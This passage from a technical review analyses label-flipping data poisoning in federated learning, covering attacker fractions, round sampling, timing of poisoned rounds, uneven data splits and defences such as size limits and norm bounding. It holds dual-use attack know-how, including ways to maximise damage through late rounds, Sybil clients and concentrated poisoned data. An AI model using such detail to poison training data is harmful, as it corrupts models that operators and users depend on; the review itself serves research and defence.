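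Dynamic flipping chooses unlikely labels because they produce a high loss, and training on high-loss examples produces a large update that pulls the shared model away from the one honest clients would train. But the update grows less than the loss does. If a model gives an airplane photo 10% for "bird" and 0.1% for "frog", the loss is 2.3 under the label "bird" and 6.9 under "frog". The derivative of the loss with respect to the falsely labelled class's logit only changes from −0.9 to −0.999. Dynamic flipping can also spread one class's false labels over several other classes, which makes it harder for any one of them to outnumber the true label.

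In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, the better rule depended on the dataset, so they tried both on each one and presented the stronger results where appropriate. Their results also reflect a larger volume of poisoned data, because they pooled the data of all malicious clients and added noisy copies, up to 20,000 examples on FEMNIST, where an honest client holds about 20. The noise changes the features as well as the labels, so adding these copies goes beyond label flipping in the strict sense.

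Dynamic flipping depends on a surrogate that resembles the real model. On FEMNIST, the shared model was LeNet, a small convolutional network. When the attacker used a different convolutional network as the surrogate, the attack did less damage. Static flipping doesn't require a surrogate, only the list of classes.

Peng and colleagues avoided this problem with dynamic flipping, which uses the current shared model to find the least likely label. This is a demanding test, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic, because someone who can read the model on a client's device could mount a stronger model poisoning attack. Peng and colleagues gave one of ten clients false labels and compared dynamic flipping with reversal. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, most aggregation rules stayed close to the accuracy of an unattacked run under both attacks. Centered clipping, which limits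 how far each update can lie from a reference point, did worse than the others under dynamic flipping. When the data were mildly non-IID, trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, fell clearly behind under dynamic flipping. Testing only static flips would have understated both weaknesses.

### Flipping part of the data

A malicious client can flip only some of the labels its rule covers. If clients hold equal IID shares of the data, and a fraction δ of them flip each source-class label with probability p, the expected share of source-class labels flipped across all clients is q = δ × p. For example, among 50 clients, ten that flip half of their airplane labels mislabel as many images as five that flip all of theirs.

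Two attacks that flip the same overall percentage of labels can still do different amounts of damage. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* held that percentage fixed and varied how many clients flipped labels. Some types of model were more robust when a few clients each flipped many labels, and others when many clients each flipped a few. Peng and colleagues varied p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and found that the best aggregation rule depended on both p and how the data was distributed.

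In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021), five organisations trained a classifier to identify a device's model from its execution times, and one, two or three of them flipped the labels on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their data. Under plain averaging, accuracy stayed above 0.9 when they flipped up to 50% and fell to nearly zero from 75%, which suggests that the classifier had learned the false labels. The drop came between 50% and 75%, where false labels begin to outnumber true ones within an affected organisation, though not necessarily across all five.

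A reported percentage of flipped labels needs to specify whether it is a share of the source class or of all the client's data. In a ten-class IID dataset, half of a client's source-class examples are 5% of its data. In one test, *GShield* has malicious clients poison 50% of their local samples, which would be ten times as many.

### Intrusion detection and other domains

Most of these rules were developed on images, but label flipping can also be used in network security, where the source class can be an attack that somebody wants to hide. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel examined federated intrusion detection in *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2024) and found that the effects vary and can be severe. They studied the subject again in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025).

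The damage from a one-pair flip can depend heavily on the dataset. *GShield* tests these flips on two network-traffic datasets, with 10 of 50 clients malicious and the attack starting after five clean rounds. Under all four existing defences tested, source-class recall was between 1.1% and 1.4% on CIC-Darknet2020 and between 51.7% and 63.3% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still about 0.72 on CIC-Darknet2020, although the model had almost stopped recognising the source class.

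With only two classes, the reversal rule inverts every label. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection* tests this on security sensor data with 20% and 30% of clients malicious, and reports severe degradation under plain averaging, especially at 30%. The attack's stated aim is to make the model miss more anomalies, but inverting every label also teaches it to raise false alarms, which operators may notice. An attacker who only wanted to hide anomalies would do better to flip only the anomaly labels.

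The type of model matters too. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) trained an intrusion detector with three clients, one of which flipped 60% of its labels. That client's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the shared model's accuracy stayed stable. But the shared model was a collection of decision trees that the server gathered from all clients, so the result doesn't carry over to FedAvg, which averages parameters.

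Label flipping also works on generative models. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied image generators that take a class label and produce a picture of that class. After the attack, a request for the target class tends to produce pictures of the source class. They found analytically that this semantic damage grows linearly with the strength of the poisoning, while the deviation from the true target distribution grows quadratically, and they checked the analysis on FEMNIST, MNIST and CIFAR-10. At low strengths the quadratic term is much smaller, so a quality check that ignores labels can easily miss the attack.

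## How many clients flip labels, and when they take part

Experiments on label flipping usually report the damage as a function of the malicious fraction δ, the share of all clients that flip labels. Researchers have tested fractions from 0.1% to 100% and disagree about which an attacker could reach. The fraction is also hard to interpret without knowing how many clients the server draws in each round and when the malicious ones take part.

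### The 50% argument

As noted earlier, a model fitted to pooled data favours the false label only once more than half of the source-class examples carry it. If the data are IID and every malicious client relabels all its airplanes as birds, that share is the malicious fraction δ. The model's average loss on airplane images, when it cannot tell the relabelled ones from the rest, is

L = −(1 − δ) log p(airplane) − δ log p(bird)

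Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, the best choice sets p(bird) = 1 − p(airplane). Setting the derivative of L to zero then gives (1 − δ) / p(airplane) = δ / p(bird), so p(airplane) = 1 − δ and p(bird) = δ. A federation with 49% malicious clients should therefore lose no recall, and one with 51% should lose all of it.

The experiments in *Federated Art Chase* nearly meet these conditions. All ten clients train in every round and adjust only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, so plain averaging approximately minimises the pooled loss. Because the clients' data are non-IID, the flipped share q should be compared with 50%. When 2.2% or 21.4% of the circles were relabelled as donuts, the attack success rate stayed at its background level. When all the circles were relabelled, it passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7.

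By this argument, the model should end up classifying every circle as a donut when 64.3% of the circles are relabelled, but the success rate reached only 12.6%. Training may have been too short, or the model may have learned that only odd-looking circles are donuts, because the clients held the drawings that were hardest for the starting model while the test circles were ordinary. There were no runs between 21.4% and 64.3%, so the position of the threshold is unknown.

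### Why the damage starts earlier

When Tolpegin and colleagues trained whole networks in 2020, recall started to fall long before 50%. One reason is that their server drew only five of the 50 clients in each round. If m of N clients are malicious and the server draws k at random, the chance that a round has no malicious client is

C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five malicious clients, this is 1,221,759 / 2,118,760, or 57.7%, so about 42% of rounds contain at least one. About 7% contain two or more, and 0.5%, or one round in 200, contain three or more. In a round with three, 60% of the source-class examples carry the false label, although the share over all clients is only 10%.

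The table sets this arithmetic beside the loss of dog recall that Tolpegin and colleagues measured when malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats.

| Malicious clients out of 50 | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with three or more of the five | Loss of dog recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2%) | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 (4%) | 19% | 0% | 3.2 |
| 5 (10%) | 42% | 0.5% | 7.9 |
| 10 (20%) | 69% | 4.8% | 25.4 |
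| 15 (30%) | 85% | 15% | 49.5 |
| 20 (40%) | 93% | 31% | 69.2 |
| 25 (50%) | 97% | 50% | 69.2 |

With 40% malicious clients, average recall over ten runs fell from 69.2% to zero. Recall must therefore have been zero in every run, even though malicious clients formed a majority in fewer than a third of the rounds. With 4% malicious clients, they could never form a majority, but recall still fell by about 3 points, so a malicious minority can do harm within a round.

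This is easier with similar classes such as dogs and cats, because the prediction for an ambiguous photo changes well before 50% of the labels are false, as the previous section showed.

Local training also helps the attacker. Pooled training mixes true and false labels in the same batches, but a malicious client trains alone for a whole pass over its data, with every dog labelled "cat". Nothing in that data pushes the dog score back up, so it can keep falling throughout the pass. An honest client starts from a model that already recognises most dogs, so its correct labels change the score only a little. When the server averages the five models, the malicious client's large change can outweigh the four honest clients' small ones. If each client took a single gradient step instead, the average would equal one step on the pooled data of those five clients.

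The damage at a given fraction also depends on the class pair. On Fashion-MNIST, recall fell by 2.4 to 29.2 points with 20% malicious clients and by at most 0.6 points with 2%. The figures for small fractions are rough. For coats, Tolpegin and colleagues report losses of about 10 points with 4% malicious clients and about 20 with 10% in their text, but 7.2 and 10.0 in their tables.

Drawing more clients per round doesn't change the average share of malicious ones, but it makes that share vary less from round to round. If five of 50 clients are malicious, the standard deviation of their share is about 13 percentage points when the server draws five clients per round and about 4 when it draws 25. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round and saw no noticeable effect on data poisoning, which they attribute to the unchanged average. But they tested much larger federations,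 where a malicious majority in a round was already very unlikely.

Some experiments put a fixed number of malicious clients in every round instead of leaving the number to chance. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* because it gives the attacker far more opportunities than random selection would. In their example, the server draws ten of 100 clients. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% probability of at least four malicious clients in a round.

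Their second example is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker who controls several clients doesn't need the same one each time. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 67%, and the chance that five given rounds all do is about 13%.

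### Early and late rounds

Tolpegin and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the malicious clients take part. They split the 200 training rounds at round 75, by which time accuracy was improving more slowly. In one set of runs the malicious clients took part only before round 75, and in another only from then on.

Early poisoning did little lasting damage. Source-class recall fell during the attack but recovered quickly once it stopped. The final models had roughly the same recall as models that were never attacked, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took another 50 to 100 rounds to converge.

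Recovery can be so fast because of the loss function. After a poisoned round, the model gives dog photos a low probability of "dog", so each correctly labelled dog photo produces a large derivative. Honest clients' updates then push the dog score up strongly, just as false labels push it down when the model is accurate.

Late poisoning leaves the model less time to recover. Recall still rebounded whenever few malicious clients were selected, even right after a round in which many of them had caused a sharp drop. When a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, recall could fall by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when the number dropped again. But training can stop before the model has recovered, and in the plotted CIFAR-10 run, final recall was about 10 points below that of a clean model.

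The last round matters most. The table compares final source-class recall between runs with at least one malicious client in the last round and runs with none in that round.

| Flip | Malicious client in last round | Only honest clients in last round | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.9% | 82.5% | 8.6 |
| Automobile → truck | 77.3% | 89.4% | 12.1 |
| Dog → cat | 57.5% | 73.1% | 15.6 |
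| Trouser → dress | 84.3% | 96.3% | 11.9 |
| Coat → shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% | 38.1 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% | 23.4 |

The average difference is 12.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 on Fashion-MNIST. An honest last round seems to repair most of the damage. Dog recall in those runs was 73.1%, above the clean model's 69.2% in the earlier comparison.

This also helps to explain the average losses. If these runs had the default 10% malicious clients, about 42% of rounds would include at least one. A loss of 15.6 points in 42% of rounds averages 6.6 points, close to the 6.1 and 7.9 that the paper reports for dogs at that fraction. An average loss of 6 or 7 points can therefore combine rounds with almost no damage and rounds that lose more than twice as much. An operator could probably undo much of the harm from plain label flipping by limiting the last few rounds to clients it had reason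 to trust, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Being available more often

The server can only select clients that are available, and many phones are not charging during the day. An attacker can keep phones plugged in at hours when honest users don't.

To simulate malicious clients that take part more often than others, Tolpegin and colleagues set the probability that each selected client would be malicious to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 from round 75 onwards, as long as enough malicious clients existed. With five malicious clients among 50 and a probability of 0.9, about 99% of rounds would have a malicious majority, compared with 0.5% under random selection. Averaged over the last 125 rounds, recall losses could exceed 20 points once at least 10% of all clients were malicious, and they grew as the probability rose. Below 10%, raising the probability made little difference, because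 two malicious clients can fill at most two of the five places in a round. The recall results are averages of three runs, and probabilities this high are an extreme case.

Even in a large federation, a small fraction of malicious clients can appear in many rounds if they are eligible when few others are. Suppose an attacker owns 1,000 of a million phones, or 0.1%. If all phones are eligible and the server draws 50 of them, about 4.9% of rounds include at least one malicious phone. If only 50,000 phones are eligible at noon and all the attacker's are among them, the malicious share of the pool is 2%, and about 64% of rounds include at least one.

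### How many phones an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that experiments with 20% to 50% malicious clients, the usual range in earlier research on untargeted poisoning, are a poor guide to real deployments. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy devices, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or exploit a popular app, and then avoid detection by anti-malware and abuse-detection services. They add that anyone with that much control could make money more directly through bank fraud, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider who controlled a double-digit percentage of clients would probably control the server too, which the usual threat model rules out.

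The suggested upper limits are 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for data poisoning is higher because that attack takes fewer resources. Both numbers are informed estimates based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not measurements from actual attacks. For an app with a billion users, 0.1% is still a million phones.

If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 clients per round from a large population, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Such a round usually includes only one, and the model then has about 20 rounds on average to recover before another is drawn.

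Shejwalkar and colleagues tested label flipping with 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 5,000 on Purchase (a dataset of shopping records) and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, drawing 25 or 50 clients per round. When 0.1% of clients flipped labels and the server used plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase.

The paper's FEMNIST figures are inconsistent. The fall from 83.4% to 81.4% mentioned earlier comes from the introduction, but the main text gives a loss of about 5 points from 82.3%. For model poisoning by 0.01% of clients, the loss is 10 points in the introduction and about 2 in the main text. It is therefore unclear which of the two attacks does more damage on FEMNIST at these small fractions of clients.

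All these figures come from each run's best round. When 95% of rounds have no malicious client, the model has probably recovered by its best round, so the score doesn't reflect any temporary damage. The attacks also flipped labels in every class, so the results don't show how much recall a single class would lose if an attack aimed all its false labels at that class.

### How much data each client may use

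These losses also depended on the very large poisoned datasets described earlier. With batches of ten and five passes over the data, an honest client with about 20 FEMNIST examples takes about ten gradient steps in a round, while a malicious client with 20,000 examples takes 10,000 steps. The malicious client's update can therefore be much larger, even if the server gives every client equal weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues confirmed that the size of the update grows with the number of relabelled examples.

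They consider 100 times the average dataset size, or about 2,000 examples on FEMNIST, a realistic upper limit for a malicious client. A phone can't process more during a short round, and an organisation could inspect its data and remove an unusually large contribution. Within this limit, they report that data poisoning had a negligible effect on plain averaging even when 10% of clients were malicious.

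The paper also calls the effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 negligible when malicious clients have datasets 1,000 times the average size and make up at most 1% of clients. This is harder to accept, because on FEMNIST that size is about 20,000 examples, which elsewhere in the paper lowered accuracy by around 5 points with 0.1% of clients malicious. The case for limiting dataset size is still strong, because a limit takes little effort to apply and removes the attacker's easiest way to gain influence. However, the server has to enforce it, for example by fixing the maximum number of gradient steps, because a malicious client can lie about how many examples it used.

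Norm bounding, which scales down any update above a set length, kept the loss under 1 point on all three datasets with up to 1% malicious clients. At 10%, poisoned updates could still do harm after scaling if the malicious clients trained on enough relabelled data.

### Newer tests at realistic fractions

*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) supports the view that large federations are hard to poison. Its cross-device test, which used text from the programming forum Stack Overflow, was larger than those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, and poisoning had no effect on plain averaging. Only 24% of the studies the paper reviewed tested cross-device federations.

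Chen and colleagues take a middle position, treating 1% to 10% malicious clients as practical. In their federation of 100 clients, ten are selected at random each round. Across image, text and table data, they found that attacks which look reliable under idealised conditions became unstable and depended much more on the dataset. Label flipping was one of the attacks they tested, but this finding also covers backdoors and model poisoning, so it is only indirect evidence about label flipping.

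The percentages they call practical are also hard to reconcile with the cross-device federations they want to imitate. One percent of their 100 simulated clients is one client, but 1% of a billion phones is ten million, so the simulation cannot match both the percentage and the number of phones an attacker might control.

High fractions of malicious clients remain common in research on model poisoning. *XFED* (2026) tests a cross-device federation of 10,000 clients in which 20% are malicious and the server draws 100 per round. The paper attributes some differences from its smaller tests to rounds that may contain few attackers or none. At these settings, a round contains 20 attackers on average, usually between 12 and 28. The chance of a round with none is about 2 in 10 billion, so rounds without attackers cannot explain the differences.

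### Small and open federations

The cost argument is weaker for small federations. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, buying 1% of a billion-phone federation would cost $250 million, but buying 1% of a 1,000-phone federation would cost $250. If an attacker instead added phones to 1,000 honest ones, making up a quarter of all clients would cost about $8,300. Label flipping doesn't require breaking into the phones, so the main obstacle is getting the operator to let them join.

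An open federation may let almost anyone join, and one attacker may be able to register many fake clients, which is known as a Sybil attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already prevent this, and argue that a provider who cannot stop millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. The assumption is reasonable for Google or Apple, but the paper's 0.1% limit depends on it and so doesn't apply to a federation that doesn't check who its clients are. Tolpegin and colleagues list other ways to gain malicious clients, including paying honest participants to poison the model for a set number of rounds. Since late rounds matter most, an attacker might only need to pay for a few late rounds.

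In cross-silo federations, one organisation can be a large share of the clients. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) simulates 12 vendors, about eight of which train in each round. A single malicious vendor would be 8.3% of the clients, would take part in about two thirds of the rounds and would supply an eighth of the updates in those rounds. The paper tests malicious fractions of 5%, 10% and 20% of the selected clients, but with eight clients selected, 5% is 0.4 of a client and 10% is 0.8. A test this small should report the number of malicious clients in each round as well as the percentage. The results also don't isolate the effect of label flipping, because the attack combines false labels with enlarged updates.

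Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning has no effect on cross-silo training in a simulation of 50 organisations that each collect data from many users. They made a small percentage of the users malicious and either spread them evenly over the organisations or concentrated them in a few. They attribute the result to the many honest users in each organisation when the malicious ones are spread out, and to the many honest organisations when they are concentrated.

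Neither explanation applies to a federation of four hospitals in which one supplies false labels, because that hospital would be 25% of the clients and would take part in every round. Under the 50% argument, clear-cut cases should be unharmed if the hospitals have similar data, but classes that are hard to tell apart are much less protected. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a takeover of a company's software unlikely because contracts and professional maintenance protect it, but an employee who enters the labels could falsify them without touching the software.

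### Strength instead of headcount

A malicious client can also increase its influence by training on each false label several times. Shah and Ghosh combine the number of malicious clients and this repetition in one measure, in their August 2026 study of federated image generators. Let πₛ and πₜ be the source and target classes' shares of the data, p the probability that a malicious client flips a source-class label, and r the weight it gives each flipped example. The effective poisoning strength is

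λ = Δ / (πₜ + Δ), where Δ = δ p r πₛ

The attack strength λ is the share of the training weight behind the target label that comes from source-class images. If the classes are equally large and malicious clients flip every source-class label, λ is δr / (1 + δr), where δ is the malicious fraction. With r = 1, a malicious fraction of 10% gives a strength of 9%, and 50% gives 33%. With r = 5, a malicious fraction of 10% already gives 33%. An attacker can get the same result as r = 5 by storing five copies of each image, which is another reason to limit how much data a client may use.

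The analysis predicts gradual damage, with no threshold at 50%. A classifier picks one class for each image, so a minority of false labels may leave its answers unchanged. A generator instead learns to reproduce the mixture it was trained on. If a third of the images labelled "2" are really pictures of 3, about a third of the "2"s it generates should look like 3s. To first order, the divergence (a measure of difference) between real source-class images and generated target-class images falls linearly with λ. The damage therefore grows linearly with λ, but not quite linearly with the malicious fraction δ, because λ grows more slowly as δ rises.

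Shah and Ghosh report close agreement between this theory and their experiments, in which all 50 clients took part in every round, but their tables support this only loosely. On FEMNIST, with malicious clients relabelling 3s as 2s and no extra weight, the divergence was 221.0 without an attack and 223.4 with 20% malicious clients, so the attack did no visible damage. The divergence then fell to 192.9 at 30%, 155.7 at 50% and 141.7 when every client was malicious.

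The two forms of the attack should also match at equal strength, but at λ = 33% the divergence was 201.3 with five-fold weighting and 155.7 without it. It fell more than three times as far from the clean value without the weighting, when half of the clients were malicious, as with it, when 10% were. On these figures, giving false labels extra weight is much less effective than adding malicious clients.

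The results for different datasets are also unusually similar. Without extra weighting, the CIFAR-10 divergences are 1.38 to 1.41 times the FEMNIST ones at all 11 malicious fractions, and both sets rise and fall at the same points. Separate training runs on photographs and handwritten characters would normally vary more, so the claim of linear growth needs independent replication before anyone uses it to predict damage.

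## When clients hold different data

The last section mostly assumed that every client holds the same share of each class. If 10% of clients are malicious, they then relabel about 10% of the airplanes, so the malicious fraction δ roughly equals the flipped share q. Real clients hold different shares, and a malicious client may hold most of the source class or none of it.

### How experiments make data uneven

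Most image datasets don't come divided among clients, so researchers divide them, usually with a Dirichlet split, which has a single setting, β. To divide the airplane images among ten clients, a researcher draws ten random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape β and divides each by their sum to get the clients' shares. The researcher then repeats the draw for every other class. Each client gets 10% of a class on average whatever β is, but a smaller β makes the shares more unequal. The table ranks the ten clients by their share of one class and gives the average share at each rank over many draws.

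| β | Largest holder | Second | Third | Fourth | Other six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 19% | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 21% | 8% | 3% | 2% |

Some papers draw each client's mix of classes rather than how each class is split among the clients. All clients can then have datasets of the same size, whereas the version above also gives some clients much more data than others. The same β can therefore describe quite different federations. Many papers also write α instead of β.

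Zhang and colleagues name a second common split, which comes from an earlier attack paper, but prefer the Dirichlet split because it is more widely used. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets the bias directly, drawing a share p of each client's data from the classes it specialises in and the rest evenly from the other classes. Muallem and colleagues sent 60% of each type of network attack to one of their three clients and shared out the rest, but made sure that attacks were at least 10% of every client's traffic. This minimum ensures that the malicious client has something to relabel.

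The extreme case is one class per client, which Peng and colleagues tested with ten clients and ten classes. If the malicious client holds all the 4s in MNIST and labels them 5, the federation contains no correctly labelled 4s, so excluding that client would not help the model recognise them.

A few datasets come with a natural split. FEMNIST has 805,263 images of 62 characters, sorted by writer. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that its writers contribute widely varying amounts of data and have distinct handwriting. Clients therefore differ in how their images look as well as in which classes they hold, and a Dirichlet split doesn't reproduce the differences in appearance. Other datasets split lines from Shakespeare by speaking role and tweets by user.

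Natural and simulated splits are hard to compare because other things usually change too. Shah and Ghosh split FEMNIST by writer and used Dirichlet splits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they also flipped a different pair of classes in each dataset. Their results can't separate the effect of the split from that of the images or the flipped classes.

### From the malicious fraction to the flipped share

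Let nₖ(s) be the number of source-class examples that client k holds, and p the probability that a malicious client flips each of them. The flipped share is

q = p × (Σ nₖ(s) over malicious clients) / (Σ nₖ(s) over all clients)

Suppose two of ten clients each hold half of the airplanes, and one of the two relabels its airplanes as birds. Then δ is 10% but q is 50%. If the malicious client is instead one of the other eight, δ is still 10% but q is 0, and the attack has no effect.

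When a Dirichlet split divides each class separately and malicious clients flip every source-class label, q equals δ on average. Its standard deviation is

√( δ(1 − δ) / (Nβ + 1) )

where N is the number of clients. The table applies this to ten clients, three of them malicious, and adds the probability that those three hold more than half of the source class.

| β | Average q | Standard deviation of q | Probability that q exceeds 50% |
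|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 6 points | 0.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 14 points | 9% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 32 points | 27% |

At β = 0.1, two runs of the same experiment with different malicious clients can easily give opposite results. The spread shrinks as the federation grows. With 1,000 clients, 10% of them malicious, the standard deviation of q is only 3 points at the same β. The malicious fraction is a poor guide mainly in small federations, which include many simulations and nearly all cross-silo projects.

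Results also vary more when data are uneven. In a CIFAR-10 test, *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) reported a standard deviation in attack success rate of 17.3 points at β = 0.1, compared with 2.9 to 7.8 points at β = 0.4 and above. The server used the paper's own defence, so this is only indirect evidence about plain averaging.

Sampling clients adds to the variation. In the example with two airplane holders, suppose the server draws five of the ten clients each round. In 28% of rounds, it draws the malicious holder but not the honest one, so every airplane label in that round is false. In another 28%, it draws the honest holder but not the malicious one. Recall on airplanes could then swing widely from round to round even though q over all clients stays at 50%.

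Choosing in advance which clients are malicious can determine an experiment's result. Li and colleagues divided 20 clients into four groups of five, gave each group its own mix of classes with p = 0.9, and made one whole group malicious. If the source class is one of the two in which a group specialises, each member of that group has 45% of its data in that class, and every other client has about 1.25%. The value of q is then about 92% if that group is malicious and about 3% if another group is, although δ is 25% in both cases.

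A test on uneven data should therefore report q as well as δ and repeat the attack with different malicious clients. With ten clients, three of them malicious, there are 120 possible groups, and a researcher can calculate q for each from the label counts without training anything. Tests should also cover the worst case, in which the clients with the most source-class data are malicious. On average, the two clients with the most data from a class hold 32% of it at β = 5, 49% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.1. Someone who hijacks phones at random is unlikely to control the clients with the most source-class data, but an insider at the hospital that treats most patients with a particular disease already has the largest share of the data on that disease.

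### The Federated Art Chase experiment

*Federated Art Chase*, written for a summer school in October 2026, shows most clearly that q matters more than δ. As described earlier, ten clients trained only the last layer of a pretrained network for 50 rounds, and the malicious ones relabelled all their circles as donuts. Each client had between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings from seven to ten classes, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with β = 0.35. The starting model correctly classified 97.5% of ordinary test drawings, but only 90.3% of the harder drawings that the clients held. The table orders the runs by flipped share.

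| Malicious clients | Share of all training data | Circles relabelled | Flipped share q | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Client 2 | 9.8% | 31 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Clients 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 | 50.1% | 296 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| Clients 4, 5 and 8 | 34.3% | 888 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| All ten | 100% | 1,381 | 100% | 97.8% |

The five-client attack failed even though those clients held half of all the training data. The three-client attack did some damage because the circles were so concentrated. The group of five has 296 circles, and client 2 has 31 of them, so client 8, which is in both groups, can hold at most 265. Clients 4 and 5, the other two in the group of three, must therefore hold at least 623, or 45% of all circles. If the random draw had made only those two malicious, q would have been at least 45% with a malicious fraction of 20%.

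The three-client attack's limited success is harder to explain. *Federated Art Chase* explains the overall pattern with the 50% argument, which accounts for the failure at 21.4% but not for the weak result at 64.3%. It otherwise offers only the two cautions mentioned earlier, that the success rate was still rising and that the starting model had already trained on most of the test circles.

Short training is probably not the whole explanation. When all ten clients were malicious, the success rate passed 50% in round 6. Correct labels have little effect while the model is still confident about circles, so when 64.3% of the labels are false, the initial push is roughly 64% as strong as when all of them are. That should have delayed the switch by a few rounds, but the model still hadn't switched after 50.

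The clients' weights may matter more than q. If each client took one plain gradient step, weighting by dataset size would give every circle the same influence, and q would be the right measure. But the clients trained for a full pass with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a client with hundreds of false circles doesn't take proportionally larger steps than one with 30 correct ones. The average then depends more on each side's total weight, and the honest clients had 65.7%. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent would test this explanation.

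The last section raised the possibility that the model learned to call only odd-looking circles donuts, and the pretrained features could explain how. The network turns each drawing into 1,280 numbers, and a linear layer with that many inputs can learn to call some of the 1,381 circles "donut" and others "circle". The honest clients' 493 circles may have kept the model classifying ordinary test circles correctly.

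The experiment uses one division of the data and one value of β, so it can't show whether a less even split would have made the attack stronger on average.

### Whether uneven data raises the damage

Suppose the model loses the source class whenever q exceeds 50% and is otherwise unharmed. With three of ten clients malicious and evenly spread data, q is 30% and the model keeps the class. At β = 0.1, it loses the class in 27% of draws. With seven of ten clients malicious, the model always loses the class if the data are even, but keeps it in 27% of draws at β = 0.1. Uneven data should therefore raise the average damage when malicious clients are a minority and lower it when they are a majority. Realistic attackers are a minority, so uneven data should usually help them on average, although most individual attacks will do less damage than they would with an average share of the class.

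Peng and colleagues' results fit this prediction fairly well. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with plain averaging, while one of the ten clients applied the reversal rule to a varying share of its labels. The table gives the model's overall accuracy.

| β | No labels flipped | 60% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Loss when all flipped (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.41% | 94.27% | 94.29% | 94.15% | 0.26 |
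| 1 | 94.37% | 93.86% | 94.02% | 94.24% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 94.07% | 93.72% | 92.78% | 83.27% | 10.80 |
| 0.05 | 94.68% | 94.18% | 92.01% | 85.73% | 8.95 |
| 0.03 | 94.26% | 93.74% | 91.59% | 83.12% | 11.14 |
| 0.01 | 94.56% | 93.56% | 88.27% | 85.05% | 9.51 |

As β falls from 1 to 0.1, the damage from the same single client rises from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. MNIST has ten classes of similar size, so accuracy would fall by about that much if the malicious client held most of one class and the model could no longer recognize that class at all. Making the data still more uneven adds little damage, since a client that already holds most of a class can gain few more examples of it.

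Luck may explain part of this pattern. If each class goes almost entirely to one random client, each of ten clients has about a 35% chance of getting no class, and an attack by such a client would have almost no effect. The table gives one accuracy per setting with no spread, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

When the client flipped 60% of its labels, accuracy fell by at most one point at any β. If the client held nearly all of one class at β = 0.01, most of that class's labels would have been false, and by the 50% argument the model should have lost the class. Together with the weak result at 64.3% in *Federated Art Chase*, this suggests that a bare majority of false labels is often not enough to make a model lose a class in practice.

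The model also matters. With softmax regression, a single-layer classifier, Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging did visibly worse than the unattacked run even with IID data. Their theory gives a general limit for plain averaging, in which the error that remains after long training is at most of order δ²A², where A is the largest distance between a malicious client's average gradient and that of the honest clients. They prove that A is bounded for softmax regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, whatever labels the malicious clients choose. But the limit covers only error on the honest clients' data, so if the malicious client is the only one with 4s, a model can stay within it and still get every 4 wrong.

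By contrast, *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), which tested intrusion detection on network traffic at β = 0.1, reports an attack success rate of only 1.85% for label flipping under plain FedAvg. Under one existing defence, the rate was 100%. At β = 0.1 the outcome depends heavily on which data the malicious clients hold, so a single low figure doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues. Showing whether the uneven split weakened the attack would require a comparison with more evenly split data, using several sets of malicious clients.

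Li and colleagues compared four defences on MNIST data split unevenly across clients, a quarter of which relabelled 5s as 8s. Accuracy on 5s fell to between 0% and 2% under all four. They left plain FedAvg out of the uneven runs because they considered it not designed for such data. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the false labels, especially since the model under Krum also failed on 9s, which nobody had relabelled. Robust aggregation rules can discard rare honest updates, and clustering methods can mistake unusual honest clients for attackers.

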